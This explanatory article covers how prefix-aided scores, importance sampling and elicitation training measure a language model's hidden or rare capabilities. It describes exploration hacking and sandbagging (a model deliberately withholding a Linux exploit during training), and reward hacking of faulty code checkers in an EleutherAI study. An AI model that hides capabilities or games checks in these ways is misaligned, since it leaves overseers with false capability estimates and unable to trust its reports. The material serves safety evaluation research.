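# Prefix-aided capability scores: how much of the success belongs to the model

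## What a prefix is and what a prefix-aided score can mean

In language model testing, a prefix is the opening part of a solution, written by a human or another model, that the tested model continues. The aided score is the model's success rate when it continues from a prefix, and the unaided score is its success rate on the same task without one. Evaluators measure a prefix's length in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), in steps, or as a share of the whole solution. For example, in *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the first *h* tokens of a correct solution and attach them to the problem, so the model writes only the rest.

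An evaluator who suspects that a model can do more than it shows may write the opening of a solution, let the model finish it, and train the model on the results. The model's score may then rise a good deal, but it is unclear how much of that score reflects the model's own ability and how much reflects the evaluator's work.

### Dangerous-capability tests and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, such as by breaking into a company's network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to do, or in some cases what the model can do itself. The evaluator wants to measure the model's best performance, because underestimating it could lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs.

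Simply asking a model to do a task rarely shows the best it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual ways to improve its performance: better prompts, tools such as a command line, several answers from which the evaluator picks the best, and software that guides the model through a long task. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading laboratories already go further and train models with reinforcement learning to draw out dangerous capabilities before release. If a dangerous capability doesn't appear even after this training, the developer has a stronger argument that the model is safe to deploy.

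All this work is called elicitation, a word people use loosely. Strictly, elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, while teaching means giving it a new one through training. Official guidance does not separate the two. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, defines capability elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a trained model's abilities to measure them. "Enhancing" could include teaching. This ambiguity matters little when the evaluator only rewords prompts, but it matters a great deal when the evaluator changes the model.

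Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why it matters whether a capability is latent or absent. A latent capability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with modest resources could do it. Teaching a model a capability it lacks presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Yet a test of behaviour alone may not distinguish the two cases, because both can start from the same score. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a rise in the score after training doesn't distinguish them either. They propose that evaluators ask whether the model could practically have produced the behaviour before training, given a finite number of attempts. They consider bare possibility too weak a standard, because a language model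 gives some tiny probability to a vast number of texts, including correct solutions.

### Why training on a model's own attempts stalls

Reinforcement learning (RL), in the form that matters here, works by trial and selection. The model makes several attempts at one task, say eight. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then works out the advantage of each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

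advantage of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The model then becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two successes.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward then equals the average, 0, so every advantage is 0 and so is the adjustment. Setlur and colleagues call this the stalling regime. GRPO, a popular version of the method, also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, but *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* explains that equal rewards still provide no learning signal. The same is true when all eight attempts succeed. Trainers can discard such groups and sample more, but *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026)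 points out that filtering cannot produce a correct attempt when the model produces none.

Training can stall even when success is possible. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success about once in 1,250 groups. All the other groups use compute without improving the model.

The innocent cause of stalling is that the task is hard to explore. The solution may depend on a step that the model almost never tries, and until it tries that step, it gets no reward no matter how good it is at the later ones.

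The other cause is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids successful actions during RL so that they are never reinforced. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (Shlegeris and Stastny, 2025), an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a hypothetical case. A model finds an unknown security hole in Linux while learning from the system's source code. Its developers later reward it for breaking into Linux machines. The model wants to keep the hole for its own use, so it never reveals it, and training cannot reinforce exploiting it.

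Both causes can produce the same flat line on a chart of reward over time. They differ in whether the model has the latent capability, and Jang and colleagues build this distinction into their formal definition. A model is exploration hacking if it produces the target solutions with extremely low probability on part of the training tasks and lack of capacity is not the reason. They suggest, only as heuristics, that a model has the capacity if it succeeds on a differently worded prompt with the same meaning, or if a small change to its weights would make it succeed. The weights test is awkward for anyone who trains with prefixes because it doesn't specify how small a change must be to count as uncovering a capability rather than adding one.

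Exploration hacking is difficult because a model has to recognise that it is in training, work out which actions to avoid, and avoid them reliably. Jang and colleagues built models that do this. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training, but are much less inclined to act on that reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about today's models, but it doesn't allow an evaluator who sees a flat line to rule out exploration hacking.

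A human-written opening helps with either cause. If the task is hard to explore, the opening can contain the step that the model would never have tried. Some attempts then succeed while others fail, so the advantages are no longer zero. If the model is hiding a capability, the opening takes away its easiest way of doing so, which is to avoid starting on the right approach.

A model given a prefix can still deliberately fail the rest of the task. How easily it can do so depends on the task. Shlegeris and Stastny argue that hiding is easiest when the model already knows the rewarded action and when that action looks very different from the failures around it. After a long prefix, the remaining steps may be so routine that the model could fail only by making a conspicuous mistake. The method is also limited by what the evaluator knows. In the Linux case, no human can write a prefix that uses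 the secret vulnerability. A prefix based on another vulnerability would test whether the model can exploit that one, but would not reveal the secret one.

### The two Redwood proposals

The idea of using human work to break a stall goes back at least to Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, from Redwood Research. (Sandbagging is the general term for deliberate underperformance.) He proposed that developers begin RL by training the model to imitate high-quality human examples on the tasks in question. From then on, the model would have to explore strategies at least as good as the human ones. Because people can hardly write out the very long chains of reasoning that current models produce, he added a less laborious alternative, "trajectory edits". A human makes small changes to what the model did, and the model trains to imitate the edited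 version.

Shlegeris and Stastny come closer to describing a prefix. In half a sentence, as one of several ways to mix outside material into a model's own attempts, they suggest that people "inject snippets of high-quality reasoning" into a chain of thought that the model otherwise writes itself. Their analysis refers readers to Greenblatt's notes for detail.

Neither text describes the full prefix method. Greenblatt has the model learn to reproduce the human's words or edits, whereas a model that continues from a prefix is rewarded for what it writes afterwards. The snippets in the Redwood analysis could go anywhere in the reasoning, and the analysis does not discuss how long they should be, whether to shorten them during training, or how to score the model once they are removed. Researchers trying to improve RL on hard problems, including Setlur and colleagues with PrefixRL, worked out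 those parts.

The Redwood analysis draws a distinction that determines how to read the result. A model may hide a latent capability, doing worse at a task than it would if it were trying to succeed. Or it may fail to live up to its potential, deliberately avoiding learning something its developers want it to learn. In the second case, the model does not have the capability and cannot use it against anyone. A developer who wants a useful skill has little reason to care whether prefix training uncovers the skill or instils it. The difference matters to someone testing for danger, because training that instils the skill creates what the test was supposed to detect. Shlegeris and Stastny warn in a parenthesis near their conclusion that countermeasures against exploration hacking "could accidentally teach the model things it didn't previously know".

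How serious the warning is depends partly on where the opening came from. Li and Liu count adding new information as one way training extends what a model can reach, and an expert's opening may well add new information. Setlur and colleagues took most of their openings from the starting model's own few successes, so that model could produce such openings, though rarely.

Training on good attempts may also fail to generalize. Greenblatt hoped that a few of them would set off a cascade, in which training on an action the model had been avoiding would weaken its general habit of avoidance, leading it to explore more, and further training would weaken the habit again. His evidence gave this only modest support. In models trained to perform poorly without a password, RL recovered the hidden performance reasonably efficiently, but not fast enough to suggest a rapid cascade. Shlegeris and Stastny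 describe the pessimistic possibility, in which a model learns to recognise outside material and performs well after a human opening but continues to underperform everywhere else. A prefix may be an especially easy cue to learn because it is visible at the start of the model's text.

### Four scores and the claims they support

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 100 tasks. In each one, the model must break into a deliberately weakened computer. An expert writes the first 40% of each solution as a prefix. The laboratory measures the model with and without the prefixes, then trains it by RL with them. After training, the laboratory tests the model again without prefixes, both on the same tasks and on 100 held-out tasks. The model was not trained on the held-out tasks and saw no prefixes for them. All figures in the table are invented.

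| Score | Claim it can support | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Aided score, before training | "Succeeds with this help" | 60% |
| Unaided score, before training | "Could already do it" | 0% |
| Unaided score, after training, same tasks | "Can do it now" | 35% |
| Unaided score, after training, held-out tasks | "Has the general skill" | 5% |

A careless reader might see 60% beside 0% and conclude that the model was hiding a 60% ability. Another might notice that the 35% involved no help and conclude that the model could do 35% of these tasks all along. A third might look only at the 0% and conclude that the model is safe.

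The 60% is best read as a result for the model and these particular openings together. The expert chose the line of attack, which may have been most of the difficulty, and a shorter or worse opening would have given a different score. The result still shows that the model can carry out the later steps often enough for training to get a signal.

The 0% unaided score before training is consistent with a model that lacks the ability, one that succeeds very rarely, and one that is hiding the ability. A high score would have been more conclusive, because it would have proved that the model could already do the tasks. How much the 0% rules out also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row.

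The 35% reflects what the trained model can really do, and for some purposes it is the most important number in the table. If the laboratory released this model, or if an attacker could repeat the training, people would face a system that can do these tasks unaided. The score is weak evidence of what the model could do before training, because a rise from 0% to 35% could mean that training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. A low score after training is more informative about earlier ability. Shlegeris and Stastny give a chess example: if a model trains on grandmasters' moves and still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably not concealing grandmaster play beforehand. They add that even this inference can fail, because a model may have ways of succeeding that no human demonstration would bring out.

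The 5% score on held-out tasks means that most of the improvement did not carry over to new tasks, if those tasks are as difficult as the ones the model trained on. It does not justify saying that the model has a general skill at breaking into computers. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, five successes are compatible with a true rate between roughly 2% and 11%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep the data behind their final results separate from the data they used for tuning, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its advice concerns prompts and settings, but the reason for it is stronger when the model itself has trained on the tasks.

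A model that scores 5% on the held-out tasks could still be dangerous. If it has a one-in-twenty chance on every task, an attacker who can try twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If it always solves the same five tasks and never the other 95, trying again doesn't help the attacker. The laboratory would have to run each task many times to find out which is true. It should also have run the held-out tasks before training, because without that baseline nobody can tell how much of the 5% came from the training. The gap between 35% and 5% could mean that the model learned the training tasks from the expert, or that it could already do them and learned to stop hiding its ability only on those tasks.

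## What probability theory says about unaided success

In the invented example, the laboratory measured a success rate of 60% with the expert's openings and 0% without them. Both figures are for the same model on the same tasks, and a short calculation connects them.

Take one task and fix a prefix length, say 50 tokens. Each time the model attempts the task unaided, it writes exactly one of the possible 50-token openings and then succeeds or fails. Its unaided score is therefore a sum over all the openings it might write:

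unaided score = Σ *P*(*z*) × *A*(*z*)

Here *P*(*z*) is the probability that the model writes the opening *z* by itself, and *A*(*z*) is its aided score when it continues from *z*. Suppose a model starts 90% of its attempts by guessing passwords, which never works, and the other 10% by reading the server's configuration, which works 30% of the time. Its unaided score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls *A*(*z*) the "prefix value function". The paper is about rare harmful responses, but the definition applies equally to correct solutions.

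The equation has conditions that are easy to break in practice. The evaluator has to place the opening in the model's own answer, as if the model had written it. Pasting it into the question as a hint creates a different prompt, with a different unaided score. The sampling settings must also stay the same throughout, because some settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes *P*(*z*) exactly zero for many openings.

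### The lower bound from one prefix

No term in the sum can be negative. An evaluator who knows only one term can therefore drop the rest and still have a floor:

unaided score ≥ *P*(*z*) × *A*(*z*)

If the model would write the expert's opening once in a million attempts and succeeds 60% of the time after it, its unaided score is at least 0.6 in a million, or about one success in 1.7 million attempts. The same two numbers barely limit how high the score could be. If the model succeeded after every other opening, its unaided score would be 99.99996%.

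The calculation can support the claim that the model could already succeed unaided, at least at the calculated rate, but never the claim that it could not. Whether one success in 1.7 million attempts is worth worrying about depends on the time and resources each attempt takes. Li and Liu's test, whether the model could practically have produced the behaviour in a finite number of attempts, therefore gives different answers for a ten-second coding problem with an automatic checker and a week-long intrusion.

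Finding *P*(*z*) takes no sampling. The evaluator runs the prefix through the model once, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token, and multiplies them. The product soon becomes tiny, so people work with its logarithm, usually the natural one. Dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and dropping the minus sign converts it into bits:

bits of help = −ln *P*(*z*) / 0.693

A probability of one in a million has a natural logarithm of −13.8, which is 19.9 bits. Each bit halves the probability, so writing this prefix by chance is about as unlikely as calling twenty coin flips correctly.

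The lower bound also means that the number of bits in a prefix limits how much it can raise the score. A 20-bit prefix can multiply the success rate by at most about a million, and a 3-bit prefix by at most eight. If a model scores 60% after a 3-bit prefix, its unaided score must be at least 7.5%. A laboratory that had seen 200 unaided failures in a row from that model should suspect a mistake in its set-up, because the chance of such a run would be at most about one in six million.

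An expert's opening is usually very improbable under the model. If its tokens average 1.5 bits each, an illustrative figure, a 200-token opening carries 300 bits, and the lower bound on unaided success falls to roughly 10⁻⁹⁰. This bound is valid but too small to be useful. Shortening the prefix never lowers the bound, because any successful attempt that begins with all 200 tokens also begins with the first 20. However, after only 20 tokens the model may succeed too rarely for the evaluator to observe a success. An evaluator who measures success at several prefix lengths can at least choose the one that gives the highest bound.

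The bits don't reliably measure how much the expert taught the model, for two reasons. First, they depend on wording as well as ideas. An expert might write "First, list the open ports" where the model would have written "Let me begin by scanning the machine". The idea is the same, but the expert's exact words may be very improbable. Second, the equation describes what the model does, which may differ from what it can do. A model gives the right first step a low probability if it has never thought of that step, but also if it knows the step and avoids it on purpose. The evaluator computes the same large number of bits in both cases.

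### Why the credit does not divide

The gain from a prefix is the aided score minus the unaided score. In the invented example the gain is 60 points, but that does not necessarily mean all 60 are due to the expert.

To see what goes wrong, give the same openings to a much weaker model that cannot carry out any of the later steps.

| | No prefix | Expert's prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 0% |
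| Tested model | 0% | 60% |

An evaluator can start from the weak model with no prefix and then add the prefix and swap in the tested model, in either order. Whichever change comes first adds nothing, and the second adds 60 points. Both accounts are correct. The prefix and the tested model are both necessary, so removing either one loses all 60 points, and crediting each with what is lost without it gives 120 points of credit for a score of 60.

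Game theorists divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which averages each contribution over the possible orders. Here it gives 30 points each. The split would be the same whether the prefix was one obvious sentence or nine tenths of the solution, as long as the four cells of the table didn't change. The equal split is therefore a convention for dividing credit and doesn't measure how close the model was to succeeding alone.

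When neither the prefix nor the tested model is necessary for success, the credit each gets still depends on the order in which the evaluator counts them. Suppose the weak model scores 0% without the prefix and 10% with it, while the tested model scores 20% without it and 60% with it. The prefix is then worth 10 points if the evaluator counts it first and 40 if the evaluator counts it last. The split also depends on the choice of weak model, and there is no single correct choice.

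Taking logarithms turns the product *P*(*z*) × *A*(*z*) into a sum, which divides the improbability of one particular text between its opening and its finish. In the one-in-a-million example, the opening accounts for 19.9 bits and the finish for 0.7, so the opening's share is 96%. That share changes if the prefix ends ten tokens later or is reworded, so it is safer to report the gain and the bits side by side than to claim that 96% of the difficulty lay in the opening.

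### Importance sampling

A better estimate of the unaided score needs more terms of the sum, and in particular the large ones. Importance sampling is the standard way to go after them when success is too rare to observe directly. Applied to openings, it works like this:

1. Choose a proposal, a second source of openings that produces promising ones far more often than the tested model does. The evaluator must be able to compute *Q*(*z*), the probability that the proposal writes *z*.
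2. Draw many openings from the proposal.
3. Let the tested model finish each one, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Multiply each success by the weight *P*(*z*) / *Q*(*z*), which corrects for how much more often the proposal writes that opening than the tested model would.
5. Average over all the draws, failures included.

Suppose the tested model writes opening A once in 1,000 attempts, succeeds half the time after it, and never succeeds otherwise. Its unaided score is 0.05%. If a proposal writes A half the time, each success gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 draws, the proposal produces about 250 successes. Their weights add up to about 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.05%. Direct sampling would produce one success every 2,000 attempts on average.

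The method fails when the proposal rarely or never writes an opening that contributes much to the true score. Suppose there is also an opening B, which the tested model writes once in 100 attempts and follows with success one time in ten. The true unaided score is now 0.15%, and two thirds of it comes from B. If the proposal never writes B, the estimate stays at 0.05% however many draws the evaluator takes. If the proposal writes B once in 10,000 draws, the method is technically unbiased again, because the average over many runs is right. But with 1,000 draws per run, a successful B appears in only about one run in every hundred. The other 99 runs give about 0.05%, which is too low. In the remaining run, the single successful B has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, far above the true score.

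Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions it takes about e^*D* draws to avoid this. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the proposal matches the target's own successes. It is the average, over those successes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is among the target's successes than under the proposal. With *D* measured in bits, each extra bit doubles the number of draws, and 20 bits require about a million. With far fewer draws, the estimate will usually be too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging reliability by the scatter of the sampled values. In the example with opening B, the values would look perfectly steady in 99 runs out of 100.

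Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the estimate to be consistent as events become ever rarer. The weight of a success drawn at random from those the target would produce itself must be negligible compared with the number of draws times the true success rate. For opening B, the weight is 100, while 1,000 draws times 0.15% is only 1.5. The two would be equal at about 67,000 draws, so the evaluator would need many times that number. However, the condition depends on the target's own successes and the true rate, which the evaluator set out to discover.

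Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the method can work well on language models. For proposals, they used unsafe versions of safety-trained models, made by adding a vector to the models' internal activations. In one of their techniques, "model switching", the unsafe version writes the start of the answer and the original model writes the rest, which amounts to prefix-aided testing. After the switch, the probabilities under the proposal and the original model are identical and cancel, so only the prefix affects the weight.

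Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered once with its most probable text, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 attempts per request. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 draws generally agreed with the rates from those 10,000 attempts. However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 attempts had produced nothing harmful. They therefore had no way of checking the method on harmful answers too rare to appear in 10,000 attempts, which is where an evaluator who keeps measuring 0% needs it most.

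Liu and colleagues' method samples from the original model without a proposal. It runs many partial answers side by side, pauses them at intervals, copies those in groups that look promising and drops some of those in crowded groups, adjusting the weights to keep the total probability the same. For requests about illegal goods, 10,000 direct attempts on Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.25%. With about a tenth of the samples, their method averaged 0.31%, and Angell and colleagues' method averaged 0.57%. In a test on toxic stories, their average over 40 runs came within about 4% of the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, but the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. The method also needs some sign of progress partway through an answer. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial answers at random, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

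### EleutherAI's test on coding exploits

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, applied importance sampling to prefixes and compared the results with measured unaided rates. The study was about reward hacking, in which a model passes an automated check of its work without doing the work.

The team used about 1,200 programming problems with deliberately faulty checkers and 26 kinds of exploit. One checker, for instance, accepts any submission that contains a particular phrase. An attempt counted as an exploit if it passed the faulty checker and failed a sound one. Each problem came with a hint containing enough information to carry out the exploit, so these rates measure how often a model takes a shortcut it has more or less been given. They don't measure a dangerous skill such as finding vulnerabilities in real software.

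The tested model was GPT-OSS-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. EleutherAI trained it to exploit by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions. The team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They had wanted to study reinforcement learning but chose fine-tuning because it allowed more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided software problems.

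For the proposal, EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploit solutions with the reasoning left out. When this donor model had to reason before answering, it still produced a successful exploit about 34% of the time, usually after reasoning that led to the exploit. EleutherAI used the first words of that reasoning as prefixes for the tested model. Because it had not trained the donor's reasoning directly, EleutherAI hoped the reasoning would still read like something the tested model might write.

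To measure the true rates, the team ran the tested model on each problem 64 times without a prefix at the first five checkpoints below, and three times at the others. The ratios in the last column are computed from the two columns before it. EleutherAI's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 differ from these by a factor of ten and do not match the rates it printed.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Measured ÷ estimated |
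|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 35 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate is three in a billion and the measured rate is about three in ten thousand. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts. Two exploits are compatible with a true rate up to about eight times lower, but even then the estimate would be about 10,000 times too small.

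The early estimates are also erratic. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the measured rate rose by half while the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000. Each early estimate typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights, as in the example with opening B. EleutherAI had generated only one to three completions for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefix length. The write-up also lists slightly different checkpoint numbers in its methods and results, so some rows may compare slightly different moments in training, though this could hardly produce a gap of 90,000.

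From checkpoint 76 onwards the estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The formula allows this because it averages weights, and a weight exceeds 1 whenever the tested model is more likely than the donor to write a given prefix. After enough training on exploits, this evidently happened often. EleutherAI took a shortcut in computing *Q*(*z*) by using only prefixes from the donor's successful attempts without adjusting their probabilities for that selection. It checked the effect on a subset of problems and found a correction of between 0.78 and 1.24, which is too small to explain an estimate four times too high.

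Four kinds of exploit first appeared at checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate at that checkpoint was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the measured 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. EleutherAI gives this match little weight because estimates for all kinds of exploit were converging on the measured rates at about that time. At the next checkpoint, the estimate for these four was again about five times too low.

EleutherAI also compared prefixes from three sources at the first checkpoint: the donor, a fine-tuned model from a different family (Qwen 3 8B), and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team prompted to write reasoning that led to the exploit. Each cell shows the logarithm of the prefix's probability under the tested model, then the exploit rate with that prefix.

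| Source of the prefix | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (copy of the tested model) | −15.8; 4.1% | −30.9; 4.1% | −86.9; 13.1% | −145.9; 18.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | −44.5; 3.8% | −60.4; 1.0% | −147.8; 7.6% | −264.9; 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8; 0.5% | −39.0; 0.5% | −127.3; 0.9% | −327.9; 0.9% |

EleutherAI does not state the base of these logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, a five-word donor prefix comes to about 23 bits and a five-word Claude prefix to about 42. For 100-word prefixes, the figures are about 210 and 473 bits.

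The donor's row also shows how quickly the lower bound shrinks as the prefix gets longer. Going from five words to 100 raised the aided score from 4.1% to 18.6%, a factor of 4.5, so the longer prefix looks better on that score alone. But the product of probability and aided score fell from about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶⁴.

Claude's prefixes are the closest in the experiment to an expert's opening, because an outsider wrote them knowing the solution. They were much less probable than the donor's and worked less often. Qwen's were the least probable at most lengths, but EleutherAI had cut them to start where Qwen first mentioned exploiting, often halfway through its reasoning or later. This probably made them less plausible as openings.

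EleutherAI took the exploits that the model had produced without any prefix and searched the reasoning before each one for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. In the other exploits at checkpoint 44, the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

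So in most of the early exploits, ordinary reasoning led by accident to code that tripped the faulty checker. In the sum at the start of this section, most of the unaided score came from ordinary openings, which each had a very low aided score but together covered nearly everything the model writes. The donor's prefixes mentioned exploiting from the start, so they covered a different and much rarer route. EleutherAI counts this against prefix-based methods in general.

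It is uncertain how far that carries over to dangerous capabilities. A model can fool a faulty checker by accident, but it is much less likely to complete a twenty-step network intrusion that way, so accidental routes may contribute less there and the underestimate may be smaller. But a long task often has several sound strategies, and the expert's prefix covers only one.

EleutherAI had more success with trends. It used the slope of the early estimates to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. With the first three checkpoints, slopes from the donor's prefixes ranked every case that later crossed the threshold above every case that didn't, while slopes from Claude's prefixes did about as well as chance. With only the first two, the donor's prefixes gave the correct order in 90% of such pairs and Claude's in 27%, which is worse than chance. There were only 16 cases,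 and eight of the ten that didn't cross the threshold came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI points out that telling those eight from the cases that did cross is much easier than predicting what will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run.

### What a human-written prefix leaves out

An evaluator with one expert opening cannot use importance sampling, because *Q*(*z*), the probability that the expert would write the same 200 tokens again, is unknown. If the evaluator assumes that the expert always writes exactly this opening and sets *Q*(*z*) to 1, the weight becomes *P*(*z*) and the average becomes *P*(*z*) × *A*(*z*), which is the lower bound again. It cannot estimate the whole sum, because this hypothetical expert never writes any other opening.

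Asking more experts helps only a little. If ten experts write different openings of the same length, the evaluator can add up the ten products, but the total is still only a lower bound. To improve on it, the evaluator would need a model that writes openings like the experts' and gives their probabilities, and would have to sample many openings from it. The evaluator also needs the tested model's token probabilities, which a company offering the model over the internet may not disclose.

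Setlur and colleagues had better evidence, because they took most of their openings from the starting model's own rare successes. One success in several thousand attempts is direct evidence of the model's unaided success rate before training, so the lower bound is unnecessary.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has developed the propensity bound (PRBO) for a closely related purpose. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another. When the behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt receives no reward, so the training stalls for the same reason as in the previous section. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk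 on Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) explains that drawing responses from a separate proposal model gives a smoother reward, which is a mathematical lower bound.

Bounds of this kind usually come from taking the logarithm before averaging. For openings, the inequality is:

ln(unaided score) ≥ average of [ln *P*(*z*) − ln *Q*(*z*) + ln *A*(*z*)]

where the average runs over openings from the proposal. If the proposal always writes the same opening, ln *Q*(*z*) is zero and the right-hand side is the logarithm of the single-prefix bound. Taking logarithms first also tames the huge weights that spoiled some of EleutherAI's estimates, at the price of giving only a floor. Transluce applies its bound to prompts, however, so what it establishes is how readily the model misbehaves when a user writes that particular prompt.

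Researchers who forecast rare behaviour after release face the same calculation on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and extrapolate from the largest values they observe to many more queries than they could test. According to Angell and colleagues, estimating these probabilities by sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten output instead. This is the single-prefix bound with the whole answer as the prefix, and it leaves out every other answer that would have done the same harm.

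Extrapolating from a more harmful model can miss routes in the same way. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, blends the tested model with an unsafe one, measures failure rates in blends where failures are common, and extrapolates back to the original model. A commenter gave a hypothetical counterexample in which the unsafe model insults people with the word "numbskull", while the original is much more likely to say "buffoon". Blending in more of the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more frequent, so the extrapolation estimates the original model's rate of "numbskull" and misses "buffoon".

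These rates and bounds also apply only to one exact wording of the task. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their harmful requests, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, paraphrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

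## How success changes with prefix length in models that are not trained further

An aided score from one prefix does not reveal which part of the prefix helped. An evaluator can find out more by cutting the same solution at several points and measuring the score at each:

1. Take a solution that reaches a correct answer.
2. Cut it at several lengths, for example after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.
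3. Run the model many times from each cut, keeping its weights fixed, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Run it just as many times from length zero, with the same instructions, tools and sampling settings.
5. Plot a separate curve for each task.

Without step 4, a score of 30% after a short prefix could be a gain of 30 points or no gain at all.

The number of continuations run from each prefix limits how precisely the success curve can be measured. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of how language models search for solutions to logic puzzles, cut each response at nine points and ran 16 continuations from each point. If none of the 16 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%.

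*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) treats a curve of this kind as a running total. If *A*₀ is the unaided score and *A*ₜ is the aided score after step *t* of the solution, then:

*A*ₜ = *A*₀ + (*A*₁ − *A*₀) + (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + … + (*A*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁)

Each bracket is the gain from one step. A complete correct solution always succeeds, so the gains from all steps add up to 100% minus the unaided score. Tasks with the same unaided score therefore differ only in where the gains occur.

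### Jumps and gradual rises

Suppose a model scores 0% after each of the first three cuts and 70% after the fourth. The text between the third and fourth cuts contains something the model rarely produces by itself. Often this is a decisive idea, such as a trick that a proof depends on. But the text may just reveal the answer, so the evaluator has to read it.

A gradual rise can come from a task with many routine steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, its unaided score is 11%. It scores 33% after a prefix of five steps and 80% after nine. No single step is decisive, and the prefix helps only by leaving the model fewer steps to get wrong. On a logarithmic scale this curve is a straight line, because each supplied step multiplies the score by 1.25. For someone testing a dangerous capability, the gradual curve is arguably the more worrying one, because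 the model already has every skill the task needs, and an attacker could make up for the missing prefix by trying repeatedly or checking each step.

Averaging over tasks can make sudden jumps in success look like a gradual climb. If success on five tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at prefix lengths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% respectively, the average rises by 20 points at each of those lengths. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the model is a little unreliable at every task, when it actually lacks a single idea in each.

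Real curves can combine both shapes. *Many Solutions, One Answer* measured how firmly a model had settled on its eventual solution, rather than whether it succeeded. This commitment built up over much of the reasoning and jumped further when the model first tried out an assignment.

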